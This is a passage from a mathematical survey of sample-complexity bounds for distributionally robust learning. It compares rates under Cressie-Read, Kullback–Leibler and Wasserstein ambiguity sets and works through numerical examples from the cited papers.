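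Aigner-Horev and colleagues explain why the change comes at $k=2$ by looking at events of every probability. The frequency of an event in the sample typically misses its probability $p$ by about $\sqrt{p/n}$. When $p$ is small, the robust risk changes at a rate of order $(\rho/p)^{1/k}$ per unit of $p$. The product is

$$\rho^{1/k}\,p^{1/2-1/k}\,n^{-1/2}.$$

For $k>2$ the power of $p$ is positive, so common events cause the largest errors, which are of order $1/\sqrt n$. For $k<2$ the power is negative, so the largest errors come from the rarest events that a sample is likely to contain. These have $p$ about $1/n$, which gives errors of order $n^{-1/k^*}$. At $k=2$ rare and common events contribute equally.

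### The error for one model

Duchi and Namkoong's Theorem 2 turns this into a bound for any fixed model $f$ with losses in $[0,M]$, where $M\ge1$. If $n\ge\max\{k,3\}$, then with probability at least $1-2e^{-t}$,

$$|R_\rho(P_n,f)-R_\rho(P,f)|\le10Mc^2\max\Big\{\frac c{c-1},2\Big\}\,n^{-1/\max\{k^*,2\}}\Big(\frac1k+\sqrt{t+2\ln n}\Big).$$

For the proof, fix a threshold $\eta$. Let $G(\eta)$ be the expression that the dual minimises, and let $G_n(\eta)$ be the same expression with $P_n$ in place of $P$. Their difference has two parts.

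The first is the random deviation of $G_n(\eta)$ from its mean. McDiarmid's inequality is too weak here. Replacing one loss can change $G_n(\eta)$ by as much as $cMn^{-1/k^*}$, so the inequality gives a margin of order $n^{1/2-1/k^*}$, which doesn't shrink as $n$ grows when $k=2$. A stronger inequality applies because $G_n(\eta)$ is a convex function of the $n$ losses. If changing the losses by a vector $v$ changes such a function by at most $\ell$ times the Euclidean length of $v$, then with probability at least $1-2e^{-t}$ the function is within $\ell M\sqrt{2t}$ of its mean.

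The triangle inequality gives the value of $\ell$. Changing the losses by $v$ changes $G_n(\eta)$ by at most

$$c\,n^{-1/k^*}\Big(\sum_i|v_i|^{k^*}\Big)^{1/k^*}.$$

The last factor is at most the Euclidean length of $v$ when $k^*\ge2$, and at most $n^{1/k^*-1/2}$ times that length when $k^*<2$. Both cases give $\ell=c\,n^{-1/\max\{k^*,2\}}$. With $k=2$, $\rho=0.5$, $M=1$, a million examples and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.0038.

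The second part is bias. Like the robust risk on the sample, $G_n(\eta)$ is on average too low. The rare loss with $p=1/n$ shows how large the shortfall can be. The number $J$ of times it occurs in the sample is roughly Poisson with mean 1, and at $\eta=0$ the norm on the sample is $J^{1/k^*}$ times the true norm. This factor averages 0.77 for $k=2$ and 0.68 for $k=1.25$, so the norm on the sample is on average a quarter to a third too low. Duchi and Namkoong prove that the bias is at most of order $n^{-1/\max\{k^*,2\}}$, the same order as the first part.

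The last step is to handle the threshold $\eta$, since its best value depends on the sample. For $\eta\ge M$, no loss exceeds the threshold, so $G(\eta)=\eta$. The value of $G$ at $\eta=-M/(c-1)$ is at least $M$. Since $G$ is convex, the best threshold lies between $-M/(c-1)$ and $M$, and the same holds for $G_n$. A union bound over a grid of thresholds in this interval completes the proof and gives the term $2\ln n$.

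The theorem's constants are large. For $k=2$ and the values above, its bound for a single model is 0.42, and the bound falls below 1 only with more than about 155,000 examples. For $k=1.25$, this takes about $10^{15}$ examples.

The factor $c/(c-1)$, which comes from the length of the interval of thresholds, grows without limit as $\rho$ goes to zero, although the problem then approaches ordinary learning. The random deviation can be bounded without this factor, because the robust risk on the sample is the largest of many weighted averages of the losses. It is therefore convex in the losses and has the margin $\ell M\sqrt{2t}$ directly. Futami and Fujisawa use this form to avoid a grid of thresholds when they compare robust risk on training and validation data.

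### From one model to a class

The comparison lemma extends the theorem to a class. Applying the theorem to each member of a sup-norm cover at scale $u$ shows that, with probability at least $1-2N(u)e^{-t}$, $\Delta_n$ is at most $2u$ plus the theorem's right-hand side. If $u$ is no larger than that right-hand side, the approximation error $2u$ does not change the order of the bound. Replacing $t$ with $t+\ln N(u)$ inside the square root keeps the failure probability at $2e^{-t}$.

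Suppose that each model has $d$ parameters from a set of diameter $D$, and that every loss is $L$-Lipschitz in the parameters. Then $N(u)\le(1+DL/u)^d$. If some model's loss never exceeds $M_0$, no loss exceeds $M=LD+M_0$, and Duchi and Namkoong obtain

$$R_\rho(P,\hat f)-\inf_{f\in F}R_\rho(P,f)\le60Mc^2\max\Big\{\frac c{c-1},2\Big\}\,n^{-1/\max\{k^*,2\}}\Big(\frac1k+\sqrt{t+2d\ln(2n)}\Big)$$

with probability at least $1-2e^{-t}$. The number of parameters enters only through a square root, and the power of $n$ is the same as for one model. The covering step therefore adds nothing to the slowdown.

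With $d=10$, $k=2$, $\rho=0.5$, $M=1$ and a million examples, the formula gives 7.2, and it falls below 1 only with more than about 67 million examples. Little of the 7.2 comes from random deviation, and the rest comes from the constants used to handle bias and thresholds. For the ten-parameter class covered earlier, the logarithm of the size of a cover at scale 0.001 is at most 80, and a union bound over this cover puts every model's robust risk on the sample within 0.020 of its mean. The corollary also requires a finite sup-norm cover, so it does not apply to the thresholds on a line.

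### No method does better in $n$

Duchi and Namkoong prove a lower bound on the minimax error, the smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve. The slow rate is therefore not a weakness of the proof or of the robust learner. Their argument uses a technique of Lucien Le Cam's, which compares two distributions that are hard to tell apart from the data.

Under the first distribution the loss is always 0, so the robust risk is 0. Under the second, the loss is 1 with probability $1/(4n)$ and 0 otherwise, and by the calculation above its robust risk $r$ is of order $n^{-1/k^*}$. A sample from the second distribution is all zeros with probability at least 3/4. On such a sample, any estimator of the robust risk returns the same number for both distributions, and that number is at least $r/2$ away from at least one of 0 and $r$. So for at least one of the two distributions, the error is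 at least $r/2$ with probability at least 3/4. For $k=1.25$, $\rho=0.5$ and a million examples, $r/2$ is 0.0058.

Choosing a model doesn't always require knowing its risk, so optimisation needs a separate argument. We can add a second model whose loss is always $r/2$. If every observed loss of the first model is zero, picking the second model gives excess robust risk $r/2$ under the first distribution, while picking the first model gives the same excess under the second distribution. Duchi and Namkoong prove a bound of the same order for the linear losses $\theta x$ with $x$ in $[-1,1]$.

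A different pair of distributions gives a lower bound of order $1/\sqrt n$ for every $k$. The loss is 1 with probability just above $c^{-k^*}$ under one distribution and just below it under the other. This threshold, which is 1/2 for $k=2$ and $\rho=0.5$, is the smallest probability at which the adversary can make a loss of 1 certain. The robust risk is 1 above the threshold and falls in proportion to the distance below it. The bound follows because a sample of size $n$ cannot reliably distinguish probabilities that differ by much less than $1/\sqrt n$.

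Together, the two pairs give a lower bound with the same exponent as the upper bound, $1/\max\{k^*,2\}$, so the upper bound has the best possible power of $n$, up to a logarithm. For $k\ge2$, robustness increases the error only by constant factors. For $k=1.25$, halving the error takes 32 times as much data instead of four. The constants in the two bounds are far apart. For one model at $k=1.25$ and a million examples, the lower bound is 0.0058 and the upper bound is about 46. Duchi and Namkoong also leave the best dependence on $d$ open.

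### A fixed distribution

The rare event in the lower bound becomes rarer as $n$ grows, but if the distribution stays fixed, a large enough sample contains many instances of every event that matters. Suppose the loss is 1 with probability 0.0001 and 0 otherwise. At $k=1.25$ and $\rho=0.5$, its robust risk is 0.046. A million examples contain about 100 losses of 1, give or take 10, and an error of 10 changes the robust risk by only about 0.001.

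Duchi and Namkoong prove a general result of this kind, assuming that the robust risk has a unique minimiser $\theta^*$, that the loss is differentiable in the parameters near $\theta^*$ and has enough finite moments, and that the dual objective is smooth and strictly curved at its minimum. Under these assumptions, the error of the learned parameters shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ and is approximately normally distributed, for every $k>1$. The covariance can be estimated from the data, which gives confidence intervals. So the slow rate describes the worst distribution for each sample size. A learner who doesn't know how rare the largest losses are can't tell from the sample whether the fast rate has set in.

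Robust learning can be less statistically efficient than ordinary training even when both have the same optimal model. If one model's loss is the least likely to exceed each level, whatever that level is, then that model minimises the robust risk at every radius and for every f-divergence. This happens in linear regression with squared loss when the linear model is correct and the noise has a symmetric distribution with a single peak. The true coefficients are then optimal for both learners, but Duchi and Namkoong note that the robust estimate of them may be less efficient than least squares.

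### Other divergences

The argument about rare events works for any f-divergence. Raising an event's probability from a small $p$ to $q$ uses $p\,\varphi(q/p)$ of the budget, plus a smaller amount for lowering the other weights. With $t=q/p$, the first amount equals $q\,\varphi(t)/t$, so how rare a damaging event can be depends on how fast $\varphi(t)/t$ grows.

Li (2026), in *Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with φ-divergences*, works out the consequences for estimating the robust risk of one bounded loss. If $\varphi(t)/t$ stays bounded, no sample size works for every distribution, whichever estimator one uses. (The lower bounds assume that $\varphi$ is finite near 1.)

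Total variation, with $\varphi(t)=|t-1|/2$, is the simplest case. With a radius of 0.1, the adversary can add 0.1 to the probability of any event with positive probability. A loss that is 1 on one example in a billion and 0 otherwise therefore has a robust risk slightly above 0.1, while a loss that is always 0 has a robust risk of 0. A sample of fewer than 500 million examples probably doesn't include the rare event, so it can't distinguish the two losses. The same problem arises at any sample size if the event is rare enough.

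If $\varphi(t)/t$ grows without limit, there is a rate that holds for every distribution. The adversary can multiply an event's probability by $t$ to reach $\varepsilon$ only if $\varphi(t)/t$ is at most about $\rho/\varepsilon$, which limits $t$. If $t$ is the largest factor allowed, the event's original probability is at least $\varepsilon/t$, so about $t/\varepsilon$ examples are enough to see it. Li proves that, for the divergences in the first four rows below, the number of examples needed is of order $t/\varepsilon$ or $1/\varepsilon^2$, whichever is larger.

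| Limit on the adversary | Growth of $\varphi(t)/t$ | Examples for error $\varepsilon$, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| No weight above $1/\alpha$ | infinite beyond $1/\alpha$ | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ |
| Cressie-Read, $k\ge2$ | like $t^{k-1}$ | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ |
| Cressie-Read, $1<k<2$ | like $t^{k-1}$ | $\varepsilon^{-k^*}$ |
| Kullback–Leibler | like $\ln t$ | exponential in $\rho/\varepsilon$ |
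| Total variation, Hellinger, Burg entropy, Neyman chi-square | bounded | no number works for every $P$ |

The third row agrees with Duchi and Namkoong's rate, since an error of $n^{-1/k^*}$ corresponds to $n=\varepsilon^{-k^*}$.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the limit of the Cressie-Read family as $k$ falls to 1, and the number of examples it requires can grow exponentially as the target error shrinks. By Li's lower bound, for losses in $[0,1]$ and a radius of 0.5, any estimator can still be off by 0.01 with probability at least 1/4 after 18 million examples. For an error of 0.005, the same is true after about ten trillion.

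For the divergences in the last row, Li discusses a generalised definition that restores a rate valid for every distribution. It also allows $Q$ to put mass where $P$ has none, with a finite penalty. In the total variation example, a loss of 1 at a point that never occurs then gives a robust risk of 0.1, so the robust risk no longer jumps between impossible and extremely rare events. However, the robust risk now depends on losses at points that no sample will ever contain, so the learner has to know the loss function there.

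## Can a class with no finite sup-norm cover still be learned robustly?

Duchi and Namkoong's guarantee for a whole class relies on a finite sup-norm cover, which some very simple classes, such as thresholds on a line, do not have. Zhou and Liu (2026), in *Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning*, give another example, the classifiers that output 1 inside an interval and 0 outside it. Like thresholds, these have no finite cover below scale 1/2.

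In ordinary learning, Rademacher complexity or pattern counts can handle classes with no finite sup-norm cover. Duchi and Namkoong named as an open problem whether Rademacher averages also work for robust learning. They also mentioned localised averages, which measure only the part of a class where the averages are small.

Zhou and Liu (2023) gave a first positive answer for the $k=2$ divergence in *Sample Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning under chi-square divergence*. They proved that every class of classifiers with finite VC dimension is robustly learnable, meaning that for any $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, a single sample size works for every $P$ and gives an excess robust risk of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. They proved the converse for small radii, but it holds for every radius because the robust risk is never below the ordinary risk. If some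 classifier in the class makes no mistakes, a robust learner therefore also has ordinary error at most $\varepsilon$, which requires a finite VC dimension.

### The threshold, the power and the root

For Cressie-Read balls, the robust risk is the minimum over $\eta$ of

$$\eta+c\,\big(E_P\big[\max\{f-\eta,0\}^{k^*}\big]\big)^{1/k^*}.$$

Symmetrisation and contraction work for averages of Lipschitz functions of the loss. This expression departs from that pattern in three places.

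The best threshold $\eta$ depends on the model and the sample, but it always lies between $-M/(c-1)$ and $M$, so $f-\eta$ never exceeds $B=cM/(c-1)$. Letting $\eta$ vary adds little complexity, because for fixed Rademacher signs the supremum over $f$ and $\eta$ splits into a supremum over $f$ plus one over $\eta$. The supremum over $\eta$ averages about $0.4B/\sqrt n$.

The $k^*$-th power has unbounded slope on the whole line, but on $[0,B]$ its slope is at most $k^*B^{k^*-1}$, so contraction applies with that constant. For $\rho=0.5$ and $M=1$, the constant is 6.8 at $k=2$ and about 35,000 at $k=1.25$.

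The outer root is harder to control because its slope is infinite at zero. The simplest way to handle this is to use the inequality $|a^{1/k^*}-b^{1/k^*}|\le|a-b|^{1/k^*}$, which turns an error of order $1/\sqrt n$ in the expectation into an error of order $n^{-1/(2k^*)}$ in the robust risk.

Zhou and Liu's 2026 theorem has exactly this rate. Let $\Psi$ be the class of functions $\max\{f-\eta,0\}^{k^*}$ with $f$ in $F$ and $\eta$ in the range above. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

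$$R_\rho(P,\hat f)-\inf_{f\in F}R_\rho(P,f)\le2c\,\mathfrak R_n(\Psi)^{1/k^*}+\frac{3c^2M}{c-1}\Big(\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}\Big)^{1/(2k^*)}.$$

At $k=2$ the bound shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times as much at Duchi and Namkoong's rate. The bound's rate is slower than theirs for every $k$.

The theorem assumes that the examples come from a bounded set and that the losses are upper semicontinuous. The interval classifiers meet neither condition, because the real line is unbounded and, on an example with label 1, the loss jumps to 1 only outside the closed interval, so it takes the lower value at the endpoints. The steps above use neither assumption, though, so the gap looks repairable. Zhou and Liu also bound $\mathfrak R_n(\Psi)$ by the entropy integral of $F$ in the sup norm in all three of their examples (linear classifiers, a kernel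 class and networks with one hidden layer). This brings back the covers they set out to avoid, and using contraction instead would avoid them.

Thresholds on $[0,1]$ have no finite sup-norm cover, but they satisfy the assumptions, and their Rademacher complexity is about $0.8/\sqrt n$. With $k=2$, $\rho=0.5$, $\delta=0.05$ and a million examples, contraction and the theorem together give a valid but weak bound of 0.88 on the excess robust risk.

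Zhou and Liu also trained linear classifiers on simulated five-dimensional data and found that the test loss fell faster with $n$ for larger $k$. This agrees equally well with their rate and with Duchi and Namkoong's faster rate for $k<2$, so the experiment doesn't show which is right.

Much of the looseness comes from combining two worst cases that cannot happen together. The root is steepest when the expectation is near zero, but then the sample estimates the expectation much more accurately than $1/\sqrt n$. For 0–1 losses, a proof can take full advantage of this.

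### Robust error as a function of ordinary error

Let $f$ be the 0–1 loss of a classifier and $p$ its ordinary error, the probability of a mistake under $P$. Aigner-Horev and colleagues base their analysis on the fact that the robust risk then depends only on $p$.

Take any weights $w$ in the ball. Replace them on the set of mistakes by their average there, and on the remaining examples by their average there. The probability of a mistake under $Q$ stays the same, and by Jensen's inequality the divergence does not increase. The adversary therefore loses nothing by using only two weights, $q/p$ on mistakes and $(1-q)/(1-p)$ elsewhere, where $q$ is the inflated error. For $k=2$ the divergence of these weights simplifies to

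$$\frac{(q-p)^2}{2p(1-p)}.$$

Setting it equal to $\rho$ gives the error-inflation map

$$q(p)=p+\sqrt{2\rho\,p(1-p)}\quad\text{for }p\le\frac1{1+2\rho},$$

and $q(p)=1$ for larger $p$. For other orders the map has no such simple formula, but it still rises continuously from 0 and reaches 1 at $p_c=(1+k(k-1)\rho)^{-1/(k-1)}$.

With $\rho=0.1$, raising $p$ from 0.01 to 0.02 raises the robust risk from 0.054 to 0.083, almost three times the change in $p$.

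Since the map never decreases, choosing the classifier with the fewest mistakes on the sample (ERM) also minimises the robust 0–1 risk on the sample, as Hu and colleagues proved in 2018. A classifier that minimises the robust risk can fail to minimise the training error only where the map is flat. With $\rho=2$ the map reaches 1 at $p=0.2$, so classifiers with training errors of 30% and 45% both have robust risk 1. A robust learner may return either, while ERM would choose the one with 30%.

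This is special to losses with two values, because the mean of such a loss determines its whole distribution. The ten losses used earlier have mean 0.24 and, at $\rho=2$, a robust risk of 0.807. A model with a constant loss of 0.3 has a higher mean but a much lower robust risk, so ordinary and robust training select different models. Practical training usually minimises a loss with more than two values, such as the hinge loss.

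### Counting the examples

Robustness to reweighting thus does not change which classifier to choose under 0–1 loss, but it affects how many examples the learner needs, because the ordinary error must be estimated precisely enough for the map to give an accurate robust error.

A scale-sensitive VC bound supplies the estimate. The two-sample argument of Vapnik and Chervonenkis also works for deviations divided by their typical size, which is $\sqrt{p/n}$ for an event of probability $p$. Let $d$ be the VC dimension, $\hat p$ the error on the sample, and

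$$\Gamma=d\ln\frac{2en}d+\ln\frac8\delta.$$

Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier in the class satisfies

$$p-\hat p\le2\sqrt{\frac{p\,\Gamma}n}\quad\text{and}\quad\hat p-p\le2\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,\Gamma}n}.$$

In the realisable case, some classifier in the class makes no mistakes under $P$. Its robust risk on the sample is 0, so the classifier the robust learner picks also has robust risk 0 there and makes no training mistakes. With $\hat p=0$, the first inequality gives $p\le4\Gamma/n$, and the map from ordinary error to robust risk turns this into a bound on the robust risk. For $d=10$, a million examples and $\delta=0.05$, the ordinary error is at most 0.00055. With $k=2$ and $\rho=0.1$, the robust risk is then at most 0.011, twenty times the bound on the ordinary error.

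For general $k$, the map is of order $p+\rho^{1/k}p^{1/k^*}$. Keeping this below $\varepsilon$ requires $p$ to be below both $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon^{k^*}/\rho^{1/(k-1)}$, up to constants. Since $p$ is of order $d/n$, the sample size is of order

$$\max\Big\{\frac1\varepsilon,\ \frac{\rho^{1/(k-1)}}{\varepsilon^{k^*}}\Big\}\,(d+\ln(1/\delta)).$$

No learner can do better by more than a factor that depends on $k$. The map is strictly increasing up to $p_c$, so reaching robust risk $\varepsilon$ means reaching the ordinary error that the map sends to $\varepsilon$, and the classical lower bound for that error applies. At $k=2$ and $\rho=0.1$, a robust risk of 0.01 corresponds to an ordinary error of 0.00046, so the learner needs about 22 times as many examples as for an ordinary error of 0.01.

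The formula has no logarithmic factor in $1/\varepsilon$, but training the robust learner directly can add one. Steve Hanneke's optimal learner, which outputs a majority vote of several classifiers, removes it. The vote may lie outside the class, and for some classes the extra factor is unavoidable for any learner that outputs a member of the class.

In the agnostic case, the class need not contain a perfect classifier, and the learner must control the deviation at every error level. With $k=2$ and $\rho=1/2$ the calculation is short. The map is $p+\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ up to $p=1/2$ and equals 1 from there on, so we may treat any larger error as 1/2. For two errors $p$ and $p'$ of at most 1/2,

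$$|q(p)-q(p')|\le|p-p'|+|\sqrt p-\sqrt{p'}|,$$

and the last term is at most $|p-p'|/\sqrt{\max\{p,p'\}}$. With $p'=\hat p$, the VC bound limits $|p-\hat p|$ to $2\sqrt{\max\{p,\hat p\}\,\Gamma/n}$, so the factor $\sqrt{\max\{p,\hat p\}}$ cancels. Where the map is steep, the estimate is correspondingly precise. In total,

$$\Delta_n\le(2+\sqrt2)\sqrt{\frac\Gamma n}.$$

For $d=10$ and a million examples, this is 0.040, and the excess robust risk is at most 0.080. For the thresholds, with $d=1$, the excess is at most 0.031, compared with 0.88 from the general Rademacher bound under the same conditions.

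For other orders the cancellation is incomplete, and the largest deviations come from one end of the range of errors. For $k<2$ they come from errors of order $\Gamma/n$, and for $k>2$ from errors near $p_c$. Aigner-Horev and colleagues obtain a sample size of order

$$\max\Big\{\frac1{\varepsilon^2},\ \frac{\rho^{1/(k-1)}}{\varepsilon^{\max\{k^*,2\}}}\Big\}\,(d+\ln(1/\delta)),$$

up to logarithmic factors. Their lower bound combines two kinds of hard distribution. The realisable ones account for the power $k^*$. For the power 2, they put total probability $p_c$ on $d-1$ points that the class can label in every way, and give each point a nearly random label with a slight bias. The learner has to find the $d-1$ biases, and even the best classifier has an ordinary error between $p_c/4$ and $p_c/2$.

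The following table compares the orders for a fixed radius, without logarithms and confidence terms.

| Setting | Realisable case | Agnostic case |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | $d/\varepsilon$ | $d/\varepsilon^2$ |
| $k=2$, upper bounds of 2023 | $d/\varepsilon^2$ | $d/\varepsilon^4$ |
| $k=2$, lower bounds of 2023 | $d/\varepsilon$ | $d/\varepsilon^2$ |
| $k=2$, exact order (2026) | $d/\varepsilon^2$ | $d/\varepsilon^2$ |
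| $k=1.5$, exact order (2026) | $d/\varepsilon^3$ | $d/\varepsilon^3$ |
| $k=4$, exact order (2026) | $d/\varepsilon^{4/3}$ | $d/\varepsilon^2$ |

Of the bounds that Zhou and Liu proved in 2023, the upper bound thus gave the right rate in the realisable case and the lower bound in the agnostic case. In the agnostic case, the correction reduces the number of examples per dimension at $\varepsilon=0.01$ from the order of 100 million to the order of ten thousand. Aigner-Horev and colleagues point out that the power of four comes from the cruder inequality $q(p)\le(1+\sqrt{2\rho})\sqrt p$, which ignores the error level. In the example with $d=10$, replacing the cancellation by a bound of $\sqrt{|p-\hat p|}$ on the difference between the square roots would raise the limit on $\Delta_n$ from 0.040 to 0.145.

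The new formulas also behave correctly for small radii. In the realisable case, robustness increases them by at most a constant factor while $\rho$ is below about $\varepsilon$. In the agnostic case, the limit on $\rho$ is about $\varepsilon^{2-k}$ for $k<2$ and a constant for $k\ge2$. The earlier agnostic bounds diverge as $\rho$ goes to zero. The interval of thresholds causes this in Duchi and Namkoong's bound, and the error-inflation map uses no threshold.

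### Policies under Kullback–Leibler balls

The Kullback–Leibler divergence inflates rare errors far more. Its map from ordinary error $p$ to robust risk behaves like $\rho/\ln(1/p)$ for small $p$. With $\rho=0.5$, an error of one in a million becomes a robust risk of 0.051, compared with 0.001 for $k=2$. Aigner-Horev and colleagues leave the sample sizes for this divergence open, but their reduction carries over in the realisable case because this map is also strictly increasing until it reaches 1. A class with finite VC dimension is therefore still learnable in principle, but to reach robust risk $\varepsilon$ the learner needs an ordinary error of about $\varepsilon e^{-1-\rho/\varepsilon}$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ that is $7\times10^{-25}$, which no dataset is large enough to achieve.

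A useful guarantee needs an assumption that rules out rare bad outcomes. *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* (Blanchet, Si and colleagues, 2020) makes such an assumption for policies, which assign one of finitely many actions to each context, such as a price to each customer. Each data point consists of a context, the action an earlier policy chose, and that action's reward, which lies between 0 and $M$. A policy's robust value is its smallest average reward over a Kullback–Leibler ball, and its regret is how far that value falls below the best robust value in the class $\Pi$.

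The data contain rewards only for the actions taken. The learner therefore uses the records in which a candidate policy agrees with the recorded action, and weights each by the inverse of the probability that the earlier policy chose that action. This requires the earlier policy to choose every action with probability at least $a>0$ in every context.

The second requirement is that, given the context, each action's reward has a density of at least $b>0$ on all of $[0,M]$. The proof has three steps.

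1. Write a policy's reward as its quantile function applied to a uniform random number. By the comparison lemma, two policies, or one policy under $P$ and on the sample, have robust values that differ by at most the largest gap between their quantile functions.
2. The density condition makes the cumulative distribution function rise with slope at least $b$, so an error of $s$ in that function shifts a quantile by at most $s/b$.
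3. The cumulative distribution function at a level $t$ is the average of a 0–1 variable, which is 1 when the policy's reward is at most $t$. Ordinary uniform convergence over policies and levels therefore bounds its error.

The root and the exponential in the dual never appear, and the last step needs only a cover of the policies. The natural distance is the Hamming distance, the fraction of the observed contexts in which two policies choose different actions. If $N_H(u)$ is the largest covering number at scale $u$ over all sets of $n$ contexts, the complexity of the class is

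$$\kappa(\Pi)=\int_0^1\sqrt{\ln N_H(u^2)}\,du.$$

The scale is $u^2$ because the root-mean-square difference between two 0–1 functions is the square root of the fraction of points where they differ. With two actions, $\kappa(\Pi)$ is at most 2.5 times the square root of the VC dimension. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret of the learned policy is at most

$$\frac4{ab\sqrt n}\Big(24(\sqrt2+1)\,\kappa(\Pi)+\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)}+C\Big)$$

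for a universal constant $C$. The radius does not appear. Blanchet and colleagues also prove that, for two actions and radii up to 0.226, no method can guarantee an expected regret below $M\kappa(\Pi)/(100\sqrt n)$. The order $\kappa(\Pi)/\sqrt n$ is therefore the best possible.

The constants are again large. With uniform rewards on $[0,1]$, two actions that the earlier policy chose equally often, and a VC dimension of 10, the bound stays above 1 until there are about 14 million examples.

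The factor $1/b$ reflects the difficulty of Kullback–Leibler balls. If rewards take finitely many values, a similar bound holds, with $b$ the smallest probability of any value. If the worst reward occurs once in a million cases, $1/b$ is a million, and the bound is useless at any realistic sample size.

### Which cover each adversary requires

When the adversary can only reweight the data, covering the losses in a distance measured on the sample can be enough. The known covering proofs for an adversary who moves data points use the sup norm. For ambiguity sets that allow both reweighting and moving, Birrell and Shen cover the losses, the dual multiplier and a threshold jointly, each at its own scale, and then apply Dudley's integral.

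| Adversary | Losses | What the proof covers | Rate in $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweights, Cressie-Read | 0–1 | patterns on the sample | $n^{-1/\max\{k^*,2\}}$ |
| Reweights, Cressie-Read | bounded | losses on the sample | $n^{-1/(2k^*)}$ |
| Reweights, Cressie-Read | bounded | losses in the sup norm | $n^{-1/\max\{k^*,2\}}$ |
| Reweights, Kullback–Leibler | rewards with density at least $b$ | policies in Hamming distance | $n^{-1/2}$ |
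| Moves data | bounded and Lipschitz | losses in the sup norm, and prices | $n^{-1/2}$ |
| Moves and reweights | bounded and Lipschitz | losses in the sup norm, prices and thresholds | $n^{-1/2}$ |

(The rates omit logarithms and assume a finite entropy integral or VC dimension.)

A class with no finite sup-norm cover can still be learned against an adversary who moves inputs. In *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, Montasser (2026) proves that a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension is enough, an exponential improvement on the bound he, Hanneke and Srebro proved in 2019. His method trains a robust learner on many resampled copies of the data and combines the resulting classifiers by vote.

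The vote may lie outside the class, and in general it must, because the 2019 paper also describes classes of finite VC dimension for which every learner that outputs a member of the class fails. For those classes $\Delta_n$ cannot become small for every $P$, because the factor-two reduction would then imply that the robust learner succeeds with a member of the class. No covering argument that bounds $\Delta_n$ can therefore prove Montasser's theorem.

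## Can robust training guarantee ordinary performance with less complexity control?

Even without distribution shift, robust training can protect against a bias of ERM that Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call the optimiser's curse. ERM picks the model with the smallest sample loss, and that loss is on average lower than the model's true risk. For a million independent coin-flipping classifiers, each with a risk of 1/2, the smallest loss on 10,000 examples is about 0.476.

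In robust training, the estimate of the risk is the larger value $R_\rho(P_n,\hat f)$. The radius only has to make up for sampling error for this value to be at least $R(P,\hat f)$ with high probability. How fast the radius can shrink as $n$ grows depends on the assumptions about the loss class.

### A ball that contains the true distribution

Peyman Mohajerin Esfahani and Daniel Kuhn gave the first finite-sample answer in 2018. If the Wasserstein ball around $P_n$ contains $P$, then $R(P,f)\le R_\rho(P_n,f)$, because the robust risk is the largest expected loss over all distributions in the ball. This holds for all loss functions at once, including those outside $F$, so the argument needs no covering number.

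To choose the radius, they assume that $P$ has light tails, meaning that $E[\exp(\|Z\|^a)]$ is finite for some $a>1$. As *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) recounts, a theorem of Fournier and Guillin then gives, for $r\le1$,

$$\Pr\big(W(P,P_n)\ge r\big)\le c_1\exp\big(-c_2\,n\,r^{\max\{d,2\}}\big),$$

where the constants depend only on the tails and the dimension $d$. Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ yields the radius

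$$\rho_n=\Big(\frac{\ln(c_1/\delta)}{c_2\,n}\Big)^{1/\max\{d,2\}}.$$

For $d=20$ and a million examples, $n^{-1/d}$ is 0.50.

The earlier volume argument for Lipschitz functions shows that a better proof can't remove this rate. Integrating over all distances sharpens the constant in that argument. If $P$ is uniform on the unit cube, the average distance from a random point to the nearest sample point is at least $\frac d{d+1}\cdot\frac12n^{-1/d}$. $W(P,P_n)$ is at least as large as this average, so it is at least 0.239 for a million sample points in 20 dimensions. A distribution with all its mass at the centre of the cube is 0.476 away from $P$, so a million sample points at best halve the distance achieved by a single point.

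The radius is this large because a ball that contains $P$ bounds the sampling error of every 1-Lipschitz function, whereas the learner only needs to bound it for the functions in $F$.

### A radius that depends on the slope of the loss

Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, starts from a single loss function. The main assumption is a transportation-information inequality: for some constant $\tau$, every distribution $Q$ satisfies

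$$W(Q,P)\le\sqrt{\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)},$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the data lie in a set of diameter $D$, Pinsker's inequality gives $\tau=D^2/2$. (Gao quotes the larger constant $2D^2$.) Unbounded data also qualify if their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution.

The divergence matters because it measures how unlikely a misleading sample is. Chernoff's bound for an average below its mean has the form

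$$\Pr\big(R(P_n,f)\le a\big)\le\exp\big(-n\,\inf\{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P):E_Q[f]\le a\}\big).$$

With probability at least $1-e^{-t}$, the sample average of $f$ is therefore no lower than the smallest expected value of $f$ under any distribution $Q$ with $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le t/n$. By the assumption, every such $Q$ lies within Wasserstein distance $\sqrt{\tau t/n}$ of $P$. So the sample average falls below the risk by at most the amount that an adversary with this radius could reduce the expected loss.

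For a loss with Lipschitz constant $\|f\|_{\mathrm{Lip}}$, that amount is at most $\sqrt{\tau t/n}\,\|f\|_{\mathrm{Lip}}$. With $D=1$, $\|f\|_{\mathrm{Lip}}=1$, a million examples and 95% confidence, this bound is 0.0012 in any dimension. Gao proves a similar result for the Wasserstein distance of order 2, with the root-mean-square gradient in place of the Lipschitz constant. This result needs a stronger assumption on $P$ but gives a smaller bound for losses that are steep only in regions where $P$ has little mass.

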